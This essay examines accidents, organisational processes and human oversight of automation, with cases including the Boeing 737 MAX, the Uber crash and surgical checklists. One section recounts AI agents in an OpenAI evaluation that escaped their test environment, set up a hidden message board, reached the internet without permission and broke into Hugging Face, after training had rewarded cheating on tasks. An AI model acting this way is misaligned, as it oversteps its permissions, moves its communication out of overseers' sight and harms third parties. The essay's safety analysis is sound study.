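Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that the crew took longer and did not understand what was happening or how to resolve it. Boeing's hazard analysis had rated an MCAS malfunction as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The investigators concluded that the assumption about pilots was wrong once MCAS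 activated repeatedly, and that it was inconsistent with the "major" rating.

The three-second response was an assumption of use, which a supplier of car parts would have had to list in the safety manual. But nobody had told the Lion Air pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). Boeing had also applied evidence from one setting to another. Kroll and colleagues describe how the company argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient, although the MAX version had important differences that pilots were not told about.

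The FAA could have caught this, but it delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, so people paid by Boeing check Boeing's design on the FAA's behalf. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. JURIST lists "conflicted representation" among the main factors in that report, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment. The committee also called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" in its announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

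A better machine would very probably have prevented the Lion Air crash. If MCAS had ignored a reading that a second sensor contradicted, the misaligned sensor would have been an ordinary maintenance fault. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported Boeing's statement that its software changes would stop the conditions of that flight "from ever happening again". Boeing had an interest in saying so, but the claim is narrow enough to be plausible. The company also revised its crew manuals and pilot training at the same time, rather than relying on the software alone.

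It is less clear whether better-informed pilots could have coped with the original MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, used a checklist for a runaway stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS moves) and landed safely. One contributing factor quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* is that the aircraft's log contained no mention of that checklist or of the stall warning that had kept shaking the control column. A fuller log entry might have saved the next flight. But soon after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to the fault, and the Ethiopian aircraft still crashed.

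A better-run Boeing or FAA could have prevented both crashes more reliably by refusing to approve a subsystem that relied on a single sensor. As with Volvo's braking, the better-run organisation would have improved safety mainly by producing a better machine.

### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks by taking actions on a computer. They got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report.

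The table combines the two accounts with one detail about 17 July from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The observation did not lead to an effective response |
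| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a security evaluation who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, which had taken place on 11–13 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
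| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to their own agents | OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet one team had seen such activity in late May, and other staff had traced an alert to it on 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May", but the people who needed the information in July did not have it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. This fits the record better, since the on-call staff on 27 June had seen the sign and misjudged it.

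OpenAI concluded that the July incident was as much a failure of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, as of security, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that the model had increasingly cheated on its tasks, for example by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of its tools. Training rewards had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the incident, which is fair, because nobody has trained the same model without those rewards for comparison.

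The agents also rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased during training, and OpenAI believes it grew out of exercises in which agents were supposed to work together. But some agents refused to take part in the break-in and wrote that it was unethical.

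A model that stopped when a task was impossible or out of bounds would not have broken in, even if the same staff had missed the same warnings. That is almost true by definition, and OpenAI is still developing the training meant to produce such a model. A model that was more capable but no more likely to stop might have broken out sooner.

A better organisation using the same model would very likely have prevented this break-in. If the on-call staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, and nobody had restarted it before finding out what the agents were doing, those agents would not have reached Hugging Face two weeks later. Staff did block the routes they knew of after 5 July, but by 8 July agents had a new message board and internet access again. Even if the break-in had been prevented, the model would still have tended to cheat, which could have caused trouble in another test. OpenAI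 has since told responders to pause an activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Some of the missing protection was the standing instructions and control software that OpenAI gives its public products. It left these out of this evaluation because it wanted to measure what the models could do without safeguards. In a test designed after the incident, the company found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The same weights can therefore be far more or less hazardous depending on the software around them, and people in the organisation decide whether to switch that software on.

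### When both answers are yes

A better machine alone would probably have prevented each of these accidents. A better organisation alone probably would have too, though this is less certain for the accidents involving the pilots and the safety driver. Each accident happened only because several things went wrong together, so preventing any one of them would have been enough.

Suppose that in one year ten patients at the hospital with the head-scan tool deteriorate because the model missed their bleeds and the radiologist reached their unflagged scans too late. Either a model that flagged those bleeds or a rota under which someone read every scan within the hour would have saved all ten. The hospital could correctly say that a better model would have prevented 100% of the harm, and the vendor could correctly say the same of a better rota. Shares of preventable harm do not have to add up to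 100%, so asking what would have prevented an accident cannot tell us how to divide the blame between machine and organisation.

It can still help someone choose a remedy if they also ask what each one costs and which other accidents it would prevent. Unlike the better model, the better rota would also help patients whose scans came from the forgotten second scanner and never reached the model. But the hospital would have to pay for more radiologists every night.

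People design every machine, so any machine's fault can be traced to somebody's decision. Uber's managers and engineers switched off the Volvo's braking, Boeing chose to rely on one sensor, and OpenAI ran the training that rewarded cheating. Such decisions count as organisational failures only if people in a better-run organisation would have decided differently with what they knew at the time, and accident reports are not very good at establishing that.

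### Hindsight and missing comparisons

In a statement attached to the Tempe report, Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". But a manager who went by Uber's incident records before the crash would have worried about rear-end collisions. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car had not hit a pedestrian in any.

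But 50,000 runs were also weaker evidence than they sound. The route was 11.2 miles long, so the runs covered about 560,000 miles. By a statistical rule of thumb, when an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n (with 95% confidence). Even if the software drove every mile, the absence of deaths was compatible with one death per 187,000 miles. American roads see roughly one per hundred million, so anyone could have calculated at the time that the car might be around five hundred times as deadly as ordinary traffic.

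For every 1,000 patients at the hospital, the radiologist had 905 unflagged scans to read. Five of those scans showed bleeding, and nothing on the list distinguished them from the rest. A reviewer who examines a death will find that one of the five waited four hours, and the delay will look like an obvious error if the reviewer ignores the other 900. To judge OpenAI's on-call staff fairly, a reviewer would likewise need to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing.

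OpenAI writes in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary that they "should have". Both versions are about responding earlier, but the headline in The Next Web turns this into preventing the breach. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning and did not cover these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitors for the review to catch the kinds of behaviour that the incident involved, and a monitor tuned on one incident could easily miss the next.

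Accident reports also usually lack a comparison group. Even the flawed coal-mining study compared one unit with another, but the NTSB examined one company after one crash. Uber's division had no safety department. If most developers of self-driving cars without a fatal crash also had no safety department, the lack of one would explain little about why this crash happened at Uber. Kroll and colleagues argue that before many disasters people knew of the hazards and did not act. That may well be true, but staff in large organisations know of many hazards, and most of those never lead to a disaster. To judge how much we can learn from an ignored warning, we need to know how often people ignore similar warnings without consequences.

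The earlier Lion Air flight is a rare exception, because a different crew landed the same aircraft with the same fault. Investigators examined that flight closely because the aircraft crashed the next day. If the next crew had also coped, few people outside the airline would have heard of either flight, and MCAS would have kept relying on one sensor.

### Investigators and the causes they look for

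According to Cranfield University, the Indonesian investigators counted anything as a contributing factor if its absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Almost any accident has a huge number of these factors, so investigators must decide where to stop looking. The Indonesian team published 89 findings and nine contributing factors, including the sensor, the assumptions about pilots and the missing log entries, and did not single out one cause. The House committee, which oversees the FAA, found commercial pressure, concealment and weak regulation. These accounts are compatible, but a reader of only one might get a different idea of what to fix from a reader of the other.

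The NTSB attributed much of the Tempe crash to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It defines safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies reflected in an organisation's approach to safety. Investigators can't observe most of these directly, so they infer a poor culture from evidence such as a missing safety plan and unwatched recordings. They explain little when they then cite that culture as the reason for the missing plan. The practical findings, that Uber removed the second employee and supervisors left the recordings unwatched, don't depend on this inference.

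The investigators also described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Another investigator might have called it rule-breaking, since she had placed her phone in the console before the car left the garage. The video fits either description, but the remedies differ. Someone who sees rule-breaking will want stricter discipline. Someone who sees complacency will expect the next driver to get distracted too, and will want a camera that sounds an alarm when the driver looks away. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but sent all its recommendations to organisations. Its legal task is to improve safety, and it does not assign blame.

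OpenAI investigated itself. Outside security advisers checked its key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour. The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and why they did not act. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

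## Why do organisations with good processes still depend on human judgement?

Organisations often respond to an accident by writing a new process, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Under the rule, on-call staff no longer have to weigh whether a pause is worth the disruption. They still have to decide what evidence is enough to show that an alert is false, and nobody can settle that in advance for kinds of alert that have never occurred.

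Processes are the building blocks of any large organisation. They let a hospital treat patients in much the same way on a Sunday night as on a Monday morning, with different staff. The argument that they are never sufficient runs as follows:

1. People write processes for the cases they foresee.
2. A written process can't settle whether it applies to the case at hand.
3. Two processes can both apply and require incompatible things.
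4. Someone has to notice that a case is unusual before anyone looks for another way to handle it.
5. An organisation therefore works only because people interpret its processes, join them together and sometimes suspend them.

Researchers have documented the premises fairly well. The conclusion is more doubtful, because it contains the words "only" and "people".

### Rules do not apply themselves

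Even a very specific rule leaves something to interpret. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams discuss a rule that all personnel on a construction site must wear approved hard hats. Somebody has to decide who approves the hats, whether a visitor counts as personnel and whether the site office is part of the site. They consider this leeway minimal. A goal such as "drive safely" leaves much more, because it specifies a result but not how to achieve it. However, an organisation needs a larger number of specific rules to cover the same work, these rules have more exceptions, and following one can sometimes be dangerous. Whichever kind managers write, staff need judgement, either to translate a general rule into actions or to know when to ignore a specific one.

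How much judgement a process needs depends on how much the cases vary. Every rule needs interpretation in principle. A manager could write a second rule about when the first applies, but somebody would have to interpret that one too. If everyone on a site understands "hard hat" in the same way, though, a rule requiring hard hats needs no interpretation in practice, and a camera with simple software could check compliance.

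The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied what happens when designers underestimate that variation. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes people using a photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. The system was built around its designers' plan for making copies and could detect little beyond button presses and opened covers. When users misunderstood an instruction, the machine often displayed the next one anyway, because their actions happened to fit the plan. Suchman concluded that people draw on plans as they act, but that plans do not control what they do.

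Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, applies this to the checklist that airline pilots complete before landing. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the wheels, and he sees no technical reason why a computer couldn't perform them. Yet no airliner had fully automated the checklist when he wrote. He says this is because landing approaches differ, so pilots have to decide when to do each item and what to put off.

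In 2003, the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland made a related distinction between the general pattern people have in mind when they talk about a routine and what they do each time they carry it out. The written procedure is separate from both and may match neither. At the hospital with the head-scan tool, staff might describe the routine as "flagged scans come first", while the protocol sets a limit of fifteen minutes and tonight's radiologist is twenty minutes behind.

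That radiologist may also have to follow two protocols at once. Suppose the stroke team requires a radiologist to read every suspected stroke immediately, and a stroke scan arrives together with a flagged scan from the elderly man who fell. Both rules make sense for services that usually have more than one radiologist. But at night she is the only one, so she telephones the emergency department to ask which patient is getting worse.

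Noticing that a case is unusual can be harder than dealing with it. No protocol covers the forgotten second scanner, whose images never reach the model, but a radiologist might notice that she hasn't seen a flag from it all week. If the model flags 95 of every 1,000 scans, the chance of seeing no flags is about 5% in 30 scans and about 1% in 46 (illustrative figures, as before). A program could count each scanner's flags more reliably than she can, but somebody first has to think they are worth counting.

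People can also follow a process long after the reason for it has gone. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an army story in which an inspecting officer asks about a step in a gun drill and nobody can explain it. A veteran of the First World War later recognises that the step dates from when a soldier had to hold the horses.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is what managers think happens, from work as done, which is what staff actually do. One of Dekker's examples is aircraft maintenance between flights. Supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedures. Mechanics take it to mean that they finished the job even though a part was missing, the right tool was at another airport or the aircraft had to leave again in half an hour. They share their methods with one another and keep unofficial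 notes. Their managers value the most productive mechanics but don't acknowledge how they get the work done.

In 2013 Hale and Borys reviewed the research on workplace safety rules in *Working to rule, or working safely?* and found two models behind it. In the top-down model, experts design rules in advance as fixed and complete limits on what workers may do, and managers try to eliminate violations. In the bottom-up model, rules grow out of local practice, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to circumstances. Hale and Borys draw on both models and want organisations to make monitoring and changing the rules central to the work. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, in their study of rules in a Norwegian oil and gas organisation, quote Hale and Borys's advice to researchers to "stop bitching about the gap" and start closing it.

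An organisation can close the gap between the work and the rule by changing either one, and it isn't always obvious which to change. Perfect compliance would not remove all the danger either. In *Catching them at it*, an ethnographic study of road maintenance, Iszatt-White (2007) found major risks that crews could not eliminate or control even by following best practice.

In a work-to-rule, employees protest by following every rule exactly, and the work slows down or stops. If written processes were sufficient, this would cause little disruption. Dekker takes these disputes as evidence that following all the rules can be incompatible with getting the job done. That seems right, but the evidence has two flaws. Protesters want to cause delay, so they will choose the slowest reading of any ambiguous rule. The disputes also show a loss of output rather than safety. A railway whose drivers insist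 on every check may be late but safe, so a work-to-rule shows that railways depend on judgement to run on time, not that they depend on it to prevent crashes.

Dekker's evidence on safety comes from accidents in which people followed procedures and died. He writes that when a wildfire overran a crew at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949, the firefighters who died were those who followed the instruction to carry their tools everywhere. He also describes Swissair flight 111, which crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 and killed all 229 people on board. The pilots smelled burning and then reported smoke. The co-pilot suggested descending rapidly and dumping fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain wanted to go through the smoke checklists and put off the decision about fuel.

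Dekker calls the pilots' position a double bind. After a crash, people blame the crew for being inflexible if they kept to the checklist and for breaking the rules if they abandoned it. Threatening to punish violations makes crews wait for more evidence before they depart from a procedure, so they are more likely to crash while following it. But the Swissair crash is a weaker example than it looks, because better judgement in the cockpit would probably not have saved anyone. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2003 that the fire would have prevented a safe landing at Halifax even if the crew had started down at the first smell.

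### Who decides on an aircraft carrier

Accidents can show that a procedure failed, but not how organisations operate safely the rest of the time. In the 1980s some researchers turned to organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe the American aircraft carrier as the most extreme case. Its young crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and bombs. The three researchers spent time aboard the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains.

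Rochlin and colleagues judged written manuals necessary on an aircraft carrier, where almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so, but "far from sufficient". The manuals record old mistakes and prohibit actions known to end badly, but they offer little guidance on how to make the whole ship work. "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it," a senior chief petty officer told them. Sailors learn the rest at sea from people like him, who spend years in one speciality and move between similar ships. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training period to save money, the researchers thought the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher, though the manuals were presumably the same.

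They found that during flight operations authority moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge, though they had expected constant orders and salutes. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flights if he sees something dangerous, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise his decision afterwards, but they don't punish him for a false alarm. Officers from different units plan the next day's flights by arguing, and somebody senior gives an order only if they can't agree.

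Crews have to set the four engines of the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft, for the weight and speed of each arrival. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the *Enterprise*, which required about a million settings, and there was no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong one. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues estimated about one uncorrected error with serious consequences per million settings.

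This record seems to depend on process as well as judgement. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand, so one team's mistake can't spread to all of them. Crew in two other places repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people listen in. Experienced listeners use judgement when they react at once to anything that sounds out of place, but they can do this because the Navy designed a process in which the settings are spoken aloud. The sailor's authority to stop flying is also a rule, and a good one. The carriers are therefore equally good evidence that processes need judgement and that judgement works better inside a good process.

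The researchers call their exposure limited and their conclusions preliminary. They also did not compare these ships with less safe ones. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the early research looked at subunits, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole organisation.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known criticism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined American nuclear weapons during the Cold War, another operation with a famously good record, and found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and raised the sabotage alarm. A wiring fault set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. Staff at the airfield checked with Duluth and learned that the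 alarm was a mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop the aircraft.

Sagan agreed with Perrow that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents, as the alarm in Wisconsin nearly did. He also argued that organisations learn poorly because their members have reasons to conceal mistakes, so a clean safety record might be due in large part to luck. But the danger in Wisconsin passed because people checked the alarm with Duluth and reached the aircraft in time, so the incident weakens the case for trusting safeguards more than the case for having people who can step in.

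Authority to object is also useless if nobody exercises it. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced underneath a Japanese fishing training ship and killed nine people. An article on reliability in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) points out that the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their captain, although their job descriptions required it. It concludes that the submarine went from a high-reliability to a low-reliability organisation within hours. That may be a fair description, but if researchers can stop calling an organisation high-reliability as soon as it has an accident, no accident can count against their theory.

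### One checklist, two results

Surgery, unlike the carriers, provides death counts for the same process introduced in different ways. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics, a sponge count and introductions by name of everyone present. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when a whole province adopted checklists.

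| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Introduction | Pilot programme with a local leader, training and feedback on weaknesses | Ministry published each hospital's compliance; no compulsory team training |

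Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after, without a control group. Deaths fell by almost half in the first study and by about 8% in Ontario. The Ontario fall could be chance, but it could also be real, and a true fall of 8% would have meant about 60 fewer deaths there in three months. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a fifth lower to slightly higher, which rules out anything like the earlier result. Urbach and colleagues also note that surgical outcomes tend to improve over time anyway.

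One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks. They reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* doubts these figures in its headline. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by three-quarters among patients whose checklists were fully completed and rose by half among patients for whom staff had not completed it at all. Much of that difference is probably because staff skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

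Another explanation is that the pilot succeeded because of the people involved. Each of the eight pilot hospitals had a local investigator leading the project and support from its management. Urbach and colleagues observe that the only other programmes with effects as large as the pilot's used extensive team training or a much longer set of checklists. But nearly all the Ontario hospitals also ran some special programme or training, and those that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it later.

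Or the checklist may never have worked as well as the first study suggested. People often perform better when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, which partly answers this objection, but everyone still knew that a study was under way. Their result also rests on fewer than a hundred deaths. The share of patients who received all six of the safety measures they tracked rose from 34% to 57%. It would be surprising if that alone had halved the death rate, so either the introductions and briefings had a large effect or something else was changing.

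Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since 61% of them went home the same day, against about a tenth in the pilot study. This difference doesn't explain much, because deaths among patients who stayed in hospital also fell by only about 8%. In 2014 nobody had yet tested the checklist in a randomised trial. A year later Haugen and colleagues published one from two Norwegian hospitals, in which complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. That result makes it more likely that the checklist has some effect and that the way a hospital introduces it matters. Together, the studies suggest that a process can succeed in one organisation and achieve little in another, but none of them measured judgement, so they don't establish which human contribution was missing.

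### When a formula beats an expert

Psychologists have tested expert judgement more directly, and it has often done badly. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as which prisoners would reoffend on parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The formulas were still more accurate when the experts had more experience.

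One advantage of a formula over human judgement is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price identical cases. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Patients have reason to prefer a rule if their treatment would otherwise depend on which doctor is on duty.

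Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but you learn that he has just broken his leg. However, experts see such exceptions too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 on a test in which a formula correctly classified 83% of patients who might have a progressive brain disorder. Experienced clinicians correctly classified 58% by themselves and 75% when they could see the formula's result, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

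People with good judgement can still do harm when they override a rule, because real exceptions may be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one case in 100 is a real exception, and that a doctor recognises 80% of exceptions but mistakes 10% of ordinary cases for exceptions. In 1,000 cases she overrides the rule correctly 8 times and wrongly 99 times. Her judgement is worth having only if missing an exception does more than about twelve times as much harm as a needless override. That can easily be true when the override adds a check. A radiologist who reads an unflagged scan early because she has a bad feeling about it loses a few minutes. It is unlikely to be true when the override removes a check. On aircraft carriers, any sailor may stop flight operations on his own judgement. This seems right, since it is much safer than letting any sailor start them.

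These studies refute the idea that experts should generally trust themselves over a well-tested rule. They are less relevant to the argument about processes, because in each one a researcher had already chosen what to predict, gathered the relevant facts and selected comparable cases. The American healthcare model went wrong at the first step because it predicted costs instead of illness. But if unusual cases are rare in these studies, the studies also can't show that people handle such cases well. The claim that people are good at noticing exceptions rests mostly on stories, and people tell stories about successes, such as the radiologist who noticed the silent scanner, more often than stories about failures to notice.

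### How sensible shortcuts become dangerous

Judgement can also go wrong slowly. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Kroll and colleagues point out that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about this risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch and called what she found the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they treated the damage as acceptable and judged the next flight by that new standard. Vaughan stressed that they mostly followed NASA's own procedures for accepting risks. They were exercising judgement inside a formal process, as the argument recommends, and still came to accept a dangerous fault.

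*Challenger*'s last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. By the rule of thumb applied to Uber's test drives, the 24 earlier flights without a loss were compatible with a true loss rate as high as about one in eight. Hospital staff can also easily mistake a run of good outcomes for proof of safety. Suppose a radiologist learns that the model often flags harmless calcium deposits and starts to leave those flags until later. If one such flag in 100 is a real bleed, she has a 37% chance of meeting none in her first 100 (illustrative figures again). By then she would probably teach the shortcut to a junior colleague as something she had learned from experience.

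Dekker lists conditions that encourage this drift. Rules are often written for the worst case, so they seem excessive on most days. Managers can measure punctuality much more easily than the safety that staff have given up to achieve it. Staff see skill in actions that outsiders see as violations. He also warns that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so an investigator who finds a violation has not necessarily found a cause.

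Writing more rules can make the drift worse. After American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, headquarters sent out new rules several inches thick. A thicker rulebook contains more rules that staff find irrelevant on an ordinary day, so they get more used to ignoring it.

Dekker, like Hale and Borys, broadly recommends that organisations study departures from the rules before trying to stop them. If the radiologist's colleagues knew about her shortcut, they could check a few hundred old flags on calcium deposits and either change the protocol or tell her to stop. An airline can do something similar in advance. Dekker describes a proposal for "controlled shedding", in which pilots learn which tasks to drop first when they have too many. The airline then decides once, with time to think, what each pilot would otherwise have to decide alone under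 pressure. This suggests that an organisation can reduce, but not eliminate, its need for judgement on the spot, and that the word "only" in the argument's conclusion was too strong for much routine work.

### Does the judge have to be human?

The premises don't require a person to do the interpreting. For a long time this hardly mattered, because computers could do only what somebody had written down. The Navy tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the *Carl Vinson*, but someone would have had to enter almost everything there was to know about running the ship, which Rochlin and colleagues considered nearly impossible. An AI model that learns from examples doesn't need such a list. A language model could read the hospital's flagged-scan and stroke protocols, recognise that they conflict tonight and suggest which patient should go first. AI that can handle unforeseen cases therefore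 weakens the argument that organisations need people to interpret their processes, but barely affects the argument that they need judgement.

How far it weakens the argument depends partly on what the AI can observe. The radiologist noticed the silent scanner because she works with both the scanners and the reading list. The bleeding model receives one scan at a time, so it can't detect that a scan never arrived. This limit comes from how the hospital has connected the model, and a second program with access to the whole archive could overcome it.

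Adapting well takes more than ingenuity. Dekker says that people need to be aware of the organisation's larger goals and constraints to adapt safely. OpenAI's agents were very good at improvising when they met tasks they couldn't solve, and they used that ability to build a message board and break into another company. The Mann Gulch firefighters would have benefited from more readiness to abandon instructions, but the agents had too much of it, or the wrong kind.

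Replacing many judges with copies of one model would also change how mistakes combine. Two radiologists who each independently miss 10% of difficult bleeds will both miss only 1% of them, but two copies of a model that misses 10% will miss the same 10%. The copies would remove the inconsistency that Kahneman and colleagues complain about, but a hospital could no longer catch one copy's mistake by running another.

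Any test of how a model handles unforeseen cases can include only cases that somebody foresaw. Examinations for doctors have the same limit, so hospitals let junior doctors make more decisions as senior doctors see them cope with real patients. A hospital could introduce a model in the same gradual way, but it would need staff who could still recognise the model's bad decisions and had time to look for them.

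## What does automation do to human judgement, and how good is a human check?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial processes, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to take away the practice and knowledge people need to catch a machine's mistakes.

She starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to do without them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

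### Watching and taking over

Bainbridge points out that an operator's skill at controlling a process by hand fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore control the process like a beginner when the machine fails. The task is also likely to be hard at that point, because operators usually take over when something is already wrong. Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have learned to do so.

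Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry can't do this. At the hospital with the head-scan tool, a radiologist who comes in because the model has crashed doesn't know which patients are waiting or which scanner has been producing blurred images, as a colleague who had been reading all night would.

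Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

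Her most serious objection is about logic rather than attention. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make them, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to check them. This argument is strong when checking means doing the work again, but weaker when checking is easier. A radiologist, for example, may need only a few seconds to see whether a highlighted spot is blood, even if she might have overlooked it without the highlight.

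Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She suggests officially letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She also concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get so little practice at work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to her paper, objects that the whole field tends to treat variation in how people work as a defect to remove. It argues that few of its usual remedies would work without that variation.

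### Better while it works, worse when it fails

Bainbridge relied mostly on reasoning and examples. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of the same task. The steps in a task were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a step or took on later steps. A tool that highlights a possible bleed analyses information, and it would be more automated if it also chose an action, such as deciding which patients could go home.

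On average across the experiments, performance improved with more automation while the automation worked (a mean rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1), but got worse when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People also tended to know less about what was going on when more of the task was automated (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

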